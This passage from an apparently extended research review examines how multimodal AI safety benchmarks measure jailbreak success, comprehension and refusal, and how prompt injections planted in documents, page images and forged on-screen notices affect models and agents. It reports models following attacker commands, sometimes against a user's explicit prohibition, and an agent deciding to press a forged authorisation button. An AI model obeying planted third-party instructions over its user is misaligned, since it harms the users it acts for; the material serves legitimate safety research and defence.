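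But the carrier can have a large effect even when only understood inputs are scored. Pan and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o 2.6 had a conditional attack success rate of 15.6 per cent for typed requests, 49.8 per cent when speech carried the harmful phrase, and 62.3 per cent when drawn text carried it. The result comes from one fairly small open model and requests without elaborate framing, but it rules out any general claim that drawn text is the safer carrier.

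Even the same benchmark can produce opposite rankings of input types. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen3-Omni on Omni-SafetyBench and reports attack success rates of 83.8 per cent for images, 74.4 per cent for video and 12.6 per cent for inputs that combine every kind. In the original study, the combined inputs were the most successful against this model, at 24.2 per cent, and regrouping that study's averages could not produce a figure near 84 per cent for images.

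The most likely reason is the scoring. Guo and colleagues classify each answer to a harmful input as either refusal or compliance. A model given only a picture may just describe it. A judge looking for harmful content would mark that description as harmless, but a rule that accepts only refusals as safe would count it as compliance. Agreeing on which inputs a model understood doesn't help much if studies disagree about what counts as a success.

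### What a bare refusal hides

A reply of "I can't help with that" doesn't by itself show whether the model read the whole request or reacted only to one alarming word or the presence of an image.

Such refusals are common. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) gave models harmful requests that involved several images, and used a judge model to sort the safe answers by type. Of GPT-4o's safe answers, 30 per cent were short refusals without a reason, and only 13 per cent were refusals that correctly identified the harm. Harmless misunderstandings made up about 5 per cent of GPT-4o's safe answers and 47 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's.

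Studies treat bare refusals in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues apply their mismatch label when a response visibly fails to recognise the task, so a bare refusal normally counts as understanding. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) judges separately whether the model refused and whether its answer showed that it recognised the harm. It counts a generic refusal as failing to recognise the harm and calls this a blind refusal.

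Whether refusals without a reason count as understood can change the conditional attack success rate a great deal. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It complies with 20, refuses 30 with a relevant reason, refuses 30 with no reason and plainly misunderstands 20. The conditional rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent, if the refusals without a reason count as understood, and 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, if they do not. Since nobody knows what the model understood in those 30 cases, reporting the range is more honest than choosing one figure, and it requires no more tests.

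A comprehension probe should narrow the range, because it can get an answer about the input even when the model refuses the request. But the model may refuse the probe too, since the probe asks it to describe material that is harmful by design. Some models also refuse more often when a request includes any image. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused many more acceptable requests when they came with a blank picture. If the study counts a refused probe as a failure to understand, it discards inputs the model may have understood. The model would probably also refuse to act on these inputs, so discarding them makes a cautious model look more compliant than it is.

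Probes can also overstate what the model understood. A model told to describe a picture looks for its contents, but it may overlook them when told to carry out a task. It might also read the words in the picture correctly during the probe and still fail to connect them with the typed instruction. A stricter probe would have the model state what the user wanted done, because a refusal is only meaningful if the model understood the request.

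### Harm without understanding

The formula at the start assumed that misunderstood requests do no harm. This is not always true. In the school example, the assistant that took the quiz for an ordinary worksheet still gave away the answers. If d is the rate of harmful answers among inputs the model did not understand, the full expression is

attack success rate = u × c + (1 − u) × d.

Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 30 of those, and also gives harmful help by accident on 4 of the 40 it misunderstands. Pan and colleagues' formula counts only successful attacks on understood requests, giving 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues' formula counts all successful attacks, giving 34 out of 60, or 57 per cent. The formulas agree only when misunderstood requests never lead to a success. MMJailBench had too few such cases for the difference to matter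 much, but it could matter with a weak model.

How often accidents happen depends on what "understood" means. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on short videos filmed from the user's point of view, as if by smart glasses, each with a harmful spoken request. They asked each model what action the user wanted, then whether it could cause harm, to whom, how and with what result. A model had to identify the action and get most of the harm right to count as understanding. The models often recognised a harm and still assisted with it. The study may overstate how often, because it counted an answer as safe only if it refused or withheld harmful help for safety reasons. Some of the answers it counted as unsafe may just have been irrelevant.

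Their definition of understanding is too strict for a conditional attack success rate. Under it, a model that hears an instruction correctly and carries it out without noticing that it will hurt someone has not understood the request, so the rate would leave out an important safety failure. The rate should include every input where the model grasped the content and what the user was asking for. Whether the model then recognised the danger should be part of the result.

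Clumsiness can also hide unsafe behaviour. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) tests agents, which are models that operate software for a user, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent's action matches the attacker's exact target. On graphical interfaces, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 42.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 79 per cent when the count included attacks that redirected the agent's stated intention or disrupted its task. Some of the agent's apparent safety therefore came from inaccurate actions, and a version that clicked more accurately could be more dangerous even if its judgement stayed the same.

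### Comparing models on the same items

Conditional rates are not fully comparable between a model that reads its inputs well and one that reads them poorly, because the two models understand different sets of requests.

Suppose a test has 50 clear images and 50 blurred ones. Model A can read only the clear ones and complies with 5 of them, so its conditional rate is 10 per cent. Model B can read all 100 and complies with 5 of the clear ones and 20 of the blurred ones, perhaps because blur makes the harmful words less striking. Its conditional rate is 25 per cent. The two models complied equally often on the images both could read, so Model B's higher rate comes entirely from images that Model A couldn't read. The test doesn't show how Model A would respond if it could read them.

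A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models understood, and on those both score 10 per cent. The same method can compare two versions of a request given to one model. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on one-message and several-message versions of the same disguised requests. When a model understood both versions but only one succeeded, it was nearly always the several-message version. The paper's labels counted every refusal as understood, so this comparison still has the weakness described above.

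For MMJailBench, we can work out how much difference this could make without the individual answers. If the mismatch labels are correct, the models understood about 96 per cent of the drawn instructions. The typed versions of the other 4 per cent might all have succeeded or all have failed, so the gap between typed and drawn text on items understood in both forms must lie between about 6 and 11 points. Differences in which items the models understood therefore cannot account for the whole gap.

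Using only shared items has its own drawback, because those items are the easy ones. If 11 models each understood 80 per cent of a test, and their failures were independent, all 11 would understand only about 9 per cent of it, or about 83 of the 972 requests in Omni-SafetyBench. The real overlap is likely to be larger because hard items tend to be hard for every model, but a comparison across many models would still provide little evidence about blurred photographs, noisy recordings or anything else that only the best of them can follow. Comparing two models at a time keeps more items but uses a different set for each pair.

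The same problem affects predictions about better models. The rise from 30 to 47.5 per cent assumed that the model would comply with half of the newly understood requests, as it did with the old ones. If it complied with 20 per cent of them, the attack success rate would be 37 per cent, and if it complied with 80 per cent, 58 per cent. A conditional rate cannot be used to choose between these figures, because it covers only requests the model already understood. To find out, researchers would have to make a model understand inputs it had previously misread, for instance by supplying an accurate transcript, and measure how often it then complied with those requests.

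## Whether models that understand more also comply more

Better comprehension can raise a model's attack success rate without changing its conditional rate. *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, published in January 2026, raises the more worrying possibility that a model working on a hard problem devotes so much of its capacity to the solution that its safety training has less effect. Better reasoning would then raise the conditional rate as well.

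### Harm spread across several pictures

The paper introduces MIR-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 2,676 items, each with two to four pictures and a short text. The harmful aim becomes clear only when a model works out how the pictures relate, for example as steps in a sequence or as cause and effect. A harmless equivalent would be a photograph of an empty plot next to one of a finished shed, with a question about what happened in between. A model that connects the two would explain how to build a shed, while one that cannot might only describe what is in the photographs.

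The researchers tested 19 models and used a classifier, a model trained only to label answers, to identify harmful answers. Attack success rates ranged from 15.25 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 87.63 per cent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model.

A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, then sorted the safe answers into correct refusals (with an explanation of what is harmful about the request), unexplained refusals, harmless misunderstandings and evasions. In an evasion, the model seems to recognise the harmful aim but offers something harmless and unhelpful, such as general science on the topic. The last four columns of the table are shares of each model's safe answers.

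| Model | Attack success rate | Correct refusal | Harmless misunderstanding | Unexplained refusal | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.49% | 1.82% | 46.51% | 2.03% | 49.65% |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct | 74.74% | 2.22% | 21.30% | 5.18% | 71.30% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 78.21% | 3.77% | 10.12% | 0.69% | 85.42% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.63% | 0.91% | 8.46% | 0.30% | 90.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.63% | 2.71% | 2.89% | 62.51% | 31.89% |
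| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.15% | 73.99% | 1.87% | 0.60% | 23.54% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.25% | 87.13% | 0.57% | 2.73% | 9.57% |

### Does better reasoning raise the risk?

Among the open models, the two designed for single pictures had the lowest attack success rates. The paper also compares two chat models with their reasoning counterparts. In both pairs, the reasoning model misunderstood less often and had a higher attack success rate: Kimi-VL-Thinking's was 3.5 points higher than Kimi-VL-Instruct's, and Skywork-R1V3-38B's was 3.9 points higher than InternVL3-38B's. Results in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggest that typed text follows a similar pattern, with disguised requests working mainly on models that can decode them.

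GPT-5.1 is the clearest counterexample. Correct refusals make up 87.13 per cent of its safe answers and harmless misunderstandings only 0.57 per cent, so its low rate reflects real refusals, as GPT-5's low rate on MMJailBench seemed to. Among Google's models, the rate also fell from 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50 per cent for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39 per cent for the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

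The researchers acknowledge that the relationship does not hold at every level of ability. They suggest that the risk is greatest for models near the limit of what they can solve, and that stronger models solve the puzzles easily enough to maintain their safety behaviour. This could be right, but it is hard to test without an independent measure of each model's limit. Otherwise, the explanation could fit any result, because a capable model could be described as near its limit if it complies and well within it if it refuses.

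Even the open models only partly fit the claim. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 had a lower rate than the 8- and 38-billion versions, and QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model, had a lower rate than all seven open chat models. The paper also argues that relations requiring more abstract thinking are riskier. Analogy was the riskiest relation for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, at 93 per cent, but the least risky for GPT-5.1, at 5 per cent.

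A simpler explanation for the closed models' results is that their developers put more work into safety. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort developers put into them.

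Safety training can also matter more than size. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with special safety training scored higher on both safety and helpfulness than models more than ten times as large, including Skywork-R1V3-38B. Since the smaller model was also more helpful, its safety probably did not come merely from understanding less. However, the comparison comes from the team that trained it.

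### Removing the misunderstandings

The MIR-SafetyBench paper gives no conditional attack success rates, but we can calculate them from its figures. Let a be the attack success rate and m the share of safe answers that are harmless misunderstandings. These misunderstandings make up (1 − a) × m of all answers. Removing them from the denominator gives

conditional rate = a / (1 − (1 − a) × m).

| Step | LLaVA-1.5 | Kimi-VL-Instruct | Kimi-VL-Thinking |
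|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 46.49% | 74.74% | 78.21% |
| Safe answers (100% minus the rate) | 53.51% | 25.26% | 21.79% |
| Misunderstandings among safe answers | 46.51% | 21.30% | 10.12% |
| Misunderstandings among all answers | 24.89% | 5.38% | 2.21% |
| Answers left in the denominator | 75.11% | 94.62% | 97.79% |
| Conditional rate | 61.9% | 79.0% | 80.0% |

LLaVA-1.5's conditional rate is 46.49 / 75.11 = 61.9 per cent, about 11 points higher than the 50.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. Without this last step, LLaVA appears slightly safer than Gemini.

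The gap between the two Kimi models falls from 3.5 points to 1.0. With over 2,500 answers left for each model, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. So most of the apparent loss of safety from reasoning in this pair comes from Kimi-VL-Thinking understanding more requests, which is the less worrying of the two possibilities.

We could also exclude unexplained refusals from the denominator, since models may refuse requests they don't understand. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones, in two encodings they could not read. Excluding unexplained refusals as well puts both Kimi models at 80.1 per cent. GPT-4o mini's conditional rate changes much more, rising from 59 to 80 per cent, so we can't say confidently how that model treats the requests it understands.

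The other pair fits this account less well. The same correction raises InternVL3-38B to 83.4 per cent and Skywork-R1V3-38B to 86.1 per cent, narrowing their gap only from 3.9 to 2.7 points. Misunderstanding also accounts for only about a third of the 41-point gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Something else must explain the rest, though not necessarily reasoning.

These calculations depend on the accuracy of the judge model's labels. When a model responds to a harmful request with general science, the answer looks much the same whether the model avoided the request or only half understood it. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, also works only with text, so it had to decide whether a model had understood a set of pictures without seeing them. The paper doesn't report how well its four labels match human judgements. Relabelling 31 of Kimi-VL-Instruct's roughly 482 evasive answers as misunderstandings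 would eliminate the 1-point gap.

### How the benchmark chose its items

The researchers kept an item only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to it. They revised items that did not get a harmful answer up to five times. The benchmark therefore contains only items that this model could follow well enough to answer harmfully and did not refuse.

This alone could produce much of the pattern that the paper attributes to reasoning. Weaker models would fail to follow some items and so look safe. Models similar to Qwen2.5-VL-7B in ability and safety training would tend to make the same mistakes it does, and models with stricter training would refuse. Attack success would then rise with ability at first and fall among the best models, even if reasoning had no effect on refusal.

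The filter also weakens the paper's comparison between single and multiple pictures. The researchers gave five models a single-picture version and a multi-picture version of 546 harmful questions. With multiple pictures, the attack success rate rose from 19.4 to 65.2 per cent for GPT-4o and from 60.3 to 85.5 per cent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. But the multi-picture versions had all passed the filter, and the paper describes no similar filter for the single-picture ones, so some of the rise may come from the filtering.

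Results from Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B make it less likely that skill at reasoning across pictures is the main cause. The model is designed for single pictures, so the researchers joined each set into one wide image. If that skill were the main cause, we would expect a much smaller effect on this model. Its rate still rose from 26.7 to 57.9 per cent, a larger rise in points than GLM's, although GLM had less room to rise.

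Joining the pictures may also have made LLaVA-1.5 look less capable than it is. The model divides the joined image into 576 patches, the same number it uses for a single photograph, so each picture gets only a fraction of the usual detail. Some of its misunderstandings may have come from this loss of detail rather than from poor reasoning.

### What attention shows

The researchers also looked for the suggested neglect of safety inside four open models. If p_k is the share of an attention head's attention that goes to token k, the attention entropy is

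H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and highest, at log N, when the model spreads attention equally over N tokens. The researchers averaged entropy over the heads in each layer, divided each answer into segments, and subtracted the average for harmful answers from the average for safe ones.

With several pictures, attention entropy was lower for harmful answers, meaning that attention was more concentrated. There was no clear pattern with single pictures. In the two chat models, the difference appeared in many layers. In the two reasoning models, it appeared mainly early in the output, roughly where the models wrote out their working. The researchers think the lower entropy may be a sign that the models concentrate on solving the puzzle and leave too little capacity for safety.

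However, this analysis mainly compares specific harmful answers with long, evasive safe ones, rather than with refusals. It excluded answers shorter than 1,000 characters, which would remove most brief refusals, and even before that, correct refusals made up less than 4 per cent of the safe answers of all four models. A model may need to attend more closely to particular details to give any specific answer, whether or not it is harmful.

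Answer length could also contribute to the entropy pattern in the chat models, because later tokens in a longer answer have more text to spread their attention over. With several pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's safe answers averaged 811 tokens and its harmful ones 639. With single pictures, where the entropy pattern disappeared, the averages were 492 and 475. The effect may be small, since the pictures add many tokens, but the paper's statement that the lengths are similar does not rule it out. Length cannot explain the result for the reasoning models, whose safe and harmful answers to multi-picture items were almost equally long.

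Harmless puzzles built from the same relations between pictures would be a useful control. If correct answers to these puzzles also had lower entropy than vague ones, concentrated attention would be a sign of solving the puzzle rather than of neglecting safety. Even if they did not, the result would still be only a correlation.

### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

The claim that reasoning raises risk is older than MIR-SafetyBench. *SafeMLRM* (2025) compared five multimodal reasoning models with their four base models and found that the reasoning models gave harmful answers more often. It called this loss of safety a "reasoning tax". *Think in Safety* (2025) also found that reasoning models were easier to jailbreak than their base models. But the decline was less evident on tests of whether a model notices a danger, where some reasoning models did better than their base models.

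Comparing a reasoning model with its base model controls for more than comparing unrelated models does, but it can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because further training on mathematics or picture puzzles may weaken a model's refusals whether or not its reasoning improves. In *DeepSight* (2026), multimodal reasoning models had a slightly higher average safety rate than other multimodal models, at 56.3 against 53.8 per cent, but the two groups came from different developers with different safety training, so the difference may not come from reasoning.

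A better approach is to vary how much one model reasons. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on typed documents. When a document stated a harmful aim outright, almost all the responses were safe. When the models had to infer the same aim from scattered information, the average share of safe responses fell to 40–60 per cent, depending on the document's length and the kind of inference.

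The researchers then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that more reasoning made it less likely to comply with harmful requests. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0 per cent at low effort to 64.6 per cent at medium and 80.4 per cent at high. The model's weights, and therefore its safety training, were the same at every level.

Confusion seems unlikely to explain why the model became safer, although the study counted any response short of full harmful help as safe, including muddled answers. More reasoning should make confusion less common, and Fu and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b could usually work out harmless aims from similarly scattered information. They also examined the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b. At low effort, 72.7 per cent of its responses gave harmful help after the model pieced together the aim without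 recognising the harm. At high effort, this fell to 13.0 per cent.

Extra reasoning may help other models less. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consider safety rules as they reason, and a model without such training might use the extra reasoning only to give a better harmful answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models can often identify harmful intent but still solve the task. It attributes this to training, which teaches models to move straight from understanding a problem to solving it. That would be a version of the neglect that the MIR-SafetyBench researchers suggested, but developers could correct it without making their models less capable.

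### Separating understanding from safety training

Some evidence comes from models whose refusals changed while their understanding stayed almost the same. In *Streaming Tax*, Yang, Chen and Wang (2026) studied six models that can follow live video and decide when to speak. Developers made each one by further training an ordinary video model. When both versions watched recorded video in the same way, their average scores on three tests of understanding differed by less than 3 points. But five of the six live-video models gave harmful answers to video requests more often than the originals.

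The researchers also asked the models separately whether fulfilling each request would be harmful. Of the requests that the original model judged harmful, the live-video model in four pairs also judged 75 to 97 per cent harmful. Yet its refusal rate on these requests was 14 to 60.5 percentage points lower than the original's. Requests it had itself judged harmful accounted for 77 to 98 per cent of that decline, so weaker understanding can explain very little of it.

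In five of the six pairs, telling the models that the input was video frames, without supplying any video, widened the gap in refusals by 12 to 26 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the further training had taught the models to comply whenever a task looked like a video task. When the models ran in live mode, their average attack success rate on explicitly harmful requests fell by 33 points, mostly because they did not address the requests.

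*V-DEAL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models' internal states. A harmful video with a harmless question usually produced a weaker internal refusal signal than an openly harmful question did, even though the models had processed the video. The paper suggests that the models detect the danger, but that this does not make them likely enough to refuse.

These studies show that refusal can weaken without a change in understanding. To test whether better understanding weakens refusal, researchers would need to improve understanding while keeping safety training the same. They could make two copies of one open model and train the first on harmless puzzles with several pictures. The second would get an equal amount of harmless training with single pictures, because any further training might weaken refusals. Both copies would then receive identical safety training.

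The test items should come from people or from a procedure that does not select them by whether a particular model complies. Researchers would also need to check whether each copy understood each item. If the puzzle-trained copy complied more often on requests both copies understood, that would be good evidence that the reasoning skill itself weakens refusal. If the two complied equally often on those requests, but the puzzle-trained copy gave more harmful help overall, the difference would come only from its understanding more requests.

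## Documents and screens: reading an instruction and following it

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. Suppose a teacher asks the school's AI assistant to summarise a pile of essays, and one pupil has added a line telling AI assistants to give that essay a gold star. The assistant might be unable to read the line, read it and carry on summarising, decide to award the star but put it on the wrong essay, or give the star to that pupil's essay.

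A test that only checks for a star on that pupil's essay would score the first three outcomes the same, although only the second is what the teacher needs. It therefore helps to separate reading an instruction, deciding to follow it, and carrying it out.

### The same command as text and as a page image

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, planted commands in 191 English documents, each with a question to answer. Six models received every document twice, once as text and once as page images. If M is the model, S the system prompt, Q the user's question, D the document, A the planted command and R the software that draws the pages, the two answers are

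y_text = M(S, Q, D ⊕ A)

y_image = M(S, Q, R(D ⊕ A)),

where ⊕ means inserting the command into the document. The system prompt and question stayed as typed text, and the system prompt told the model to treat the document as untrusted. Only the carrier changed.

The three commands, all harmless, were to append a marker to the answer, to put the marker and the answer on a single line in a set format, and to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Each cell shows how often the model followed the command, first with text and then with page images.

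| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0.00% | 72.12% → 0.00% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0.00% | 5.11% → 0.00% | 0.93% → 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% → 4.48% | 61.63% → 1.92% | 0.24% → 0.00% |
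| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% → 0.61% | 89.26% → 6.69% | 3.60% → 0.00% |

Every model obeyed each command less often when it appeared in a page image than when it appeared as text, but a model's rate on one command is a poor guide to its rate on another. Testing only the append command would suggest that page images made Qwen fairly safe and left Gemini exposed. With the replace command, however, Qwen still replaced its answer more than three quarters of the time, while Gemini almost never did. Haiku's rates had little room to fall because it rarely obeyed the text version either.

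A model can answer correctly and still follow the command. In one pair of runs, Qwen correctly gave an author's birth year as 1961 both times, but it also added the attacker's marker after reading the text version.

### Reading without obeying

The models may have obeyed fewer commands in page images because they could not read them. To test this, Liu and colleagues measured reporting, understanding and execution separately on 90 of the documents. For reporting, the model had to copy out the planted passage without acting on it. For understanding, it had to pick the requested operation from four options and give the exact marker or phrase. For execution, it answered the original question as usual, and the researchers checked whether it obeyed the planted command. The arrows again run from text to page images.

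| Model and command | Reported | Understood | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, append | 2% → 67% | 9% → 7% | 73% → 0% |
| Qwen, format | 0% → 72% | 38% → 24% | 69% → 2% |
| Qwen, replace | 1% → 76% | 69% → 49% | 97% → 77% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 77% → 52% | 100% → 64% | 82% → 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 80% → 54% | 91% → 55% | 64% → 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 83% → 37% | 100% → 86% | 30% → 2% |
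| Gemini, append | 51% → 91% | 100% → 91% | 91% → 38% |
| Gemini, format | 49% → 98% | 96% → 93% | 98% → 58% |
| Gemini, replace | 99% → 96% | 99% → 99% | 27% → 0% |

Gemini's last row is the clearest case of a model reading an instruction without following it. Gemini identified 99 per cent of the replace commands in page images and executed none. GPT-5-nano identified 64 per cent of the append commands in page images and also executed none. It had identified all of them as text, so page images did make the commands harder for it to read, but this cannot explain why it did not execute the ones it identified.

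A comprehension probe can fail when a model obeys a command instead of copying it out. Qwen obeyed 89 of the 90 replace commands in text this way, and it reported almost none of the text commands overall. A study that used this probe to calculate a conditional rate would discard nearly every text input as misunderstood, including those Qwen had just obeyed. The understanding test has a similar problem, since Qwen also failed most of it in the append condition with plain text.

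A model can also act on a command without passing either test. Qwen executed 77 per cent of the replace commands in page images but identified only 49 per cent. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may act on planted text that it has only partly read.

### Changing one thing at a time

Four further comparisons help to separate legibility from obedience.

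The first keeps only documents whose question the model answered well from both the text and the page images. On the 46 documents where Qwen answered perfectly from both, it obeyed the append command 72 per cent of the time in text and 3 per cent in page images. General trouble reading pages is therefore not the cause of the difference. Qwen could still have read the evidence and missed the command, since they were in different parts of the document.

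In the second, the researchers ran the page images through text recognition and gave Qwen the transcript. This turned the pages back into text but kept most of the errors that a machine makes when reading a page. On 89 documents with append and format commands, Qwen followed the commands 71 per cent of the time with the original text, 42 per cent with the transcript and 1 per cent with the page images. Correcting the transcript's errors in the command raised its rate by only about 3 points, which could be chance, so most of the gap between transcript and original remains unexplained. The transcript also shows only what recognition software can recover from a page, which may be more than Qwen picks up while answering a question.

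The third comparison replaced each append or format command with a neutral description that still contained the marker. Qwen then never performed the operation in either form, so it had not merely been repeating an odd string it had seen.

The fourth changed only what the user said. The user either permitted or prohibited the operation in the document, without repeating what it was. Permission sharply raised Qwen's obedience to append and format commands in page images, and raised Gemini's to 100 per cent. The page images were identical, so the models must have been able to read the command in them. But they may have read it more carefully once the user had mentioned it, so this does not prove that they had read it when they ignored it. GPT-5-nano nearly always obeyed permitted commands in text but did so far less often in page images, which suggests that it also had some trouble reading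 the commands in images or connecting them with the permission.

In this comparison, Qwen also obeyed the append and format commands in text nearly every time, even when the user had told it not to.

### Where the command sits inside Qwen

Because Qwen's weights are public, Liu and colleagues could change its internal states directly. They ran it on a document with a command and on the same document with a neutral description, then took the difference at the positions the command occupied:

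δ = h(command) − h(neutral),

where h is the model's internal state at one layer. Adding δ at either of two early layers during the neutral run could make Qwen perform all three operations, although the document contained no command. Random changes of the same size did not, and neither did the same δ added elsewhere in the document. The effect was weaker with page images. Subtracting δ from a run with a command stopped Qwen from obeying, but so did random changes in several of the image tests, so this half of the experiment is less informative.

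They then stopped the rest of the model from attending to the command's own positions. For 48 documents, the table shows how often Qwen still carried out the command exactly.

| What the model could not attend to | Append, text | Format, text | Append, image | Format, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 91% | 83% | 53% | 79% |
| The command | 0% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0% | 0% |

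Blocking the positions that held the command removed it completely when the command was given as text, but made little difference when it was in an image. The image encoder combines information from across the page before the language model receives it, so patches elsewhere on the page already carried information about the command. When the researchers replaced those patches' features with features from a clean page, Qwen stopped following the command.

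If software finds a suspicious line on a page, masking that region after Qwen has encoded the picture would be too late to make the model ignore it. The software would have to erase the line from the picture before encoding. The experiment locates the command but does not explain why Qwen obeys it less often in a picture.

### Page images as a defence

A likely reason is that developers use typed text to teach models to follow instructions, and mostly use pictures as things to describe. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) built a defence on this idea in *Render Before Reading*. The application turns all untrusted text into pictures before the model reads it, but keeps the user's request as text.

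The researchers first gave six models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as writing a sentence about a cat and writing one about a dog, with one instruction typed and the other shown in a picture. When given only one instruction, the models nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or in a picture. When given both, they were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed instruction as the one in the picture.

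Training experiments support the explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned three open models on ordinary instructions shown as images, with no attacks among them, the rate at which the models obeyed commands planted in images rose by 13 to 19 points. The researchers also compared four models with versions from before instruction training. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this training raised attack success from 2 to 69 per cent in text but only from 0 to 5 per cent in images. The largest InternVL3.5 model fits the explanation less well because it already obeyed half of the text commands and almost none of the image ones before instruction training.

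These results seem to contradict FigStep, where writing a harmful request in an image made models more likely to comply. Zhang and colleagues reconcile them by treating refusal of harmful content and obedience to instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker for images. Putting text in an image therefore helps an attacker when refusal is the main obstacle, but makes it harder to get the model to follow an instruction. This could also explain why text in images succeeded less often than typed text in MMJailBench, where the elaborate framings had already weakened refusal.

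The defence protects some models much better than others. Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks found by two automated methods and seven paid experts, and counted a banking task as compromised if any attack worked. Page images cut the share of compromised tasks from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3 to 31.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 97.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the share fell by about 2 points each, or one task.

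Liu and colleagues tested whether page images still offer protection when an attacker can try several wordings. They ranked candidate commands on 30 documents, then counted each of 60 other documents as successfully attacked if any of the first few candidates worked. With one attempt, Qwen's success rate on the append command was 37 points lower for page images than for text. With eight attempts, the gap was 3 points. The format command reached 100 per cent in both forms. Some of the narrowing is inevitable because the text rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but page images do not protect a defender if attacks succeed in both forms. Gemini also lost most of its protection against these two commands, though not against the replace command. For GPT-5-nano, page images remained clearly safer than text against all three.

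The way a command is presented affects how often it works, even with a single attempt. In these later tests, when each command had its own page and different wording, Qwen obeyed the append command in page images more than half the time, compared with 5 per cent in the main experiment. When the marker was a random string, Qwen often tried to follow the command but copied the string wrongly. Strict scoring counts these cases as failed attacks, so it understates how often Qwen tried to follow the command.

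The defence also works partly by making text hard to read. Moving from the smallest type to the largest, or from the lowest resolution to the highest, raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replace command by more than 25 points. The lowest resolution also reduced its score on ordinary questions from 48.7 to 42.2, so some of the safety at that setting comes from the model not understanding the page.

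At the default setting, the models kept between 93 and 102 per cent of their text scores on the original questions. Some lost more when a question required combining two passages. Qwen kept only 62 per cent of its score and GPT-5-nano 89 per cent, while the other four kept at least 97 per cent. Models can also have trouble copying text exactly, and one misread character can spoil an edit to a program. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 100 programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6's score did not fall, but GPT-5.4 mini solved 10 fewer tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 9 fewer.

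This defence may be a good trade for a reading assistant built on a model like GPT-5-nano. It is a poor trade for Qwen, which loses the most quality on harder questions, and an attacker can still replace its answer. The defence does nothing when the untrusted material is already a picture, as it is for an agent that works from screenshots.

### Agents that mean to click and miss

*MMA-SafetyBench* tests nine models against forged notices, such as fake system alerts. The researchers inserted these notices into ordinary tasks in web browsers, desktop programs, phone apps, documents and videos, at points where they could affect the agent's next step. Every model faced the same 1,083 cases. In the browser, desktop and phone tasks, an attack succeeded only if the agent's predicted click landed inside the forged button.

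The judge model, GPT-5, gave each case one of three scores. A 5 meant that the output matched the attacker's target, a 3 that the notice had led the agent astray without such a match, and a 1 that the agent had kept to its task. The compromise rate is

compromise rate = (N_5 + N_3) / N,

where N_5 and N_3 are the numbers of cases with those scores and N is the total. The table gives results for five of the nine models on desktop programs, with the share of tasks each failed when there was no attack.

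| Model | Attack success | Compromise rate | Failed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.58% | 78.95% | 11.90% |
| GPT-5 | 75.12% | 93.78% | 21.43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.68% | 94.74% | 9.52% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.69% | 98.09% | 7.14% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.35% | 40.67% | 16.67% |

In one case, the agent had to open a scientific database and encountered a forged request to authorise access. It said it would press the button, and the user was protected only because the coordinates it gave were outside the button.

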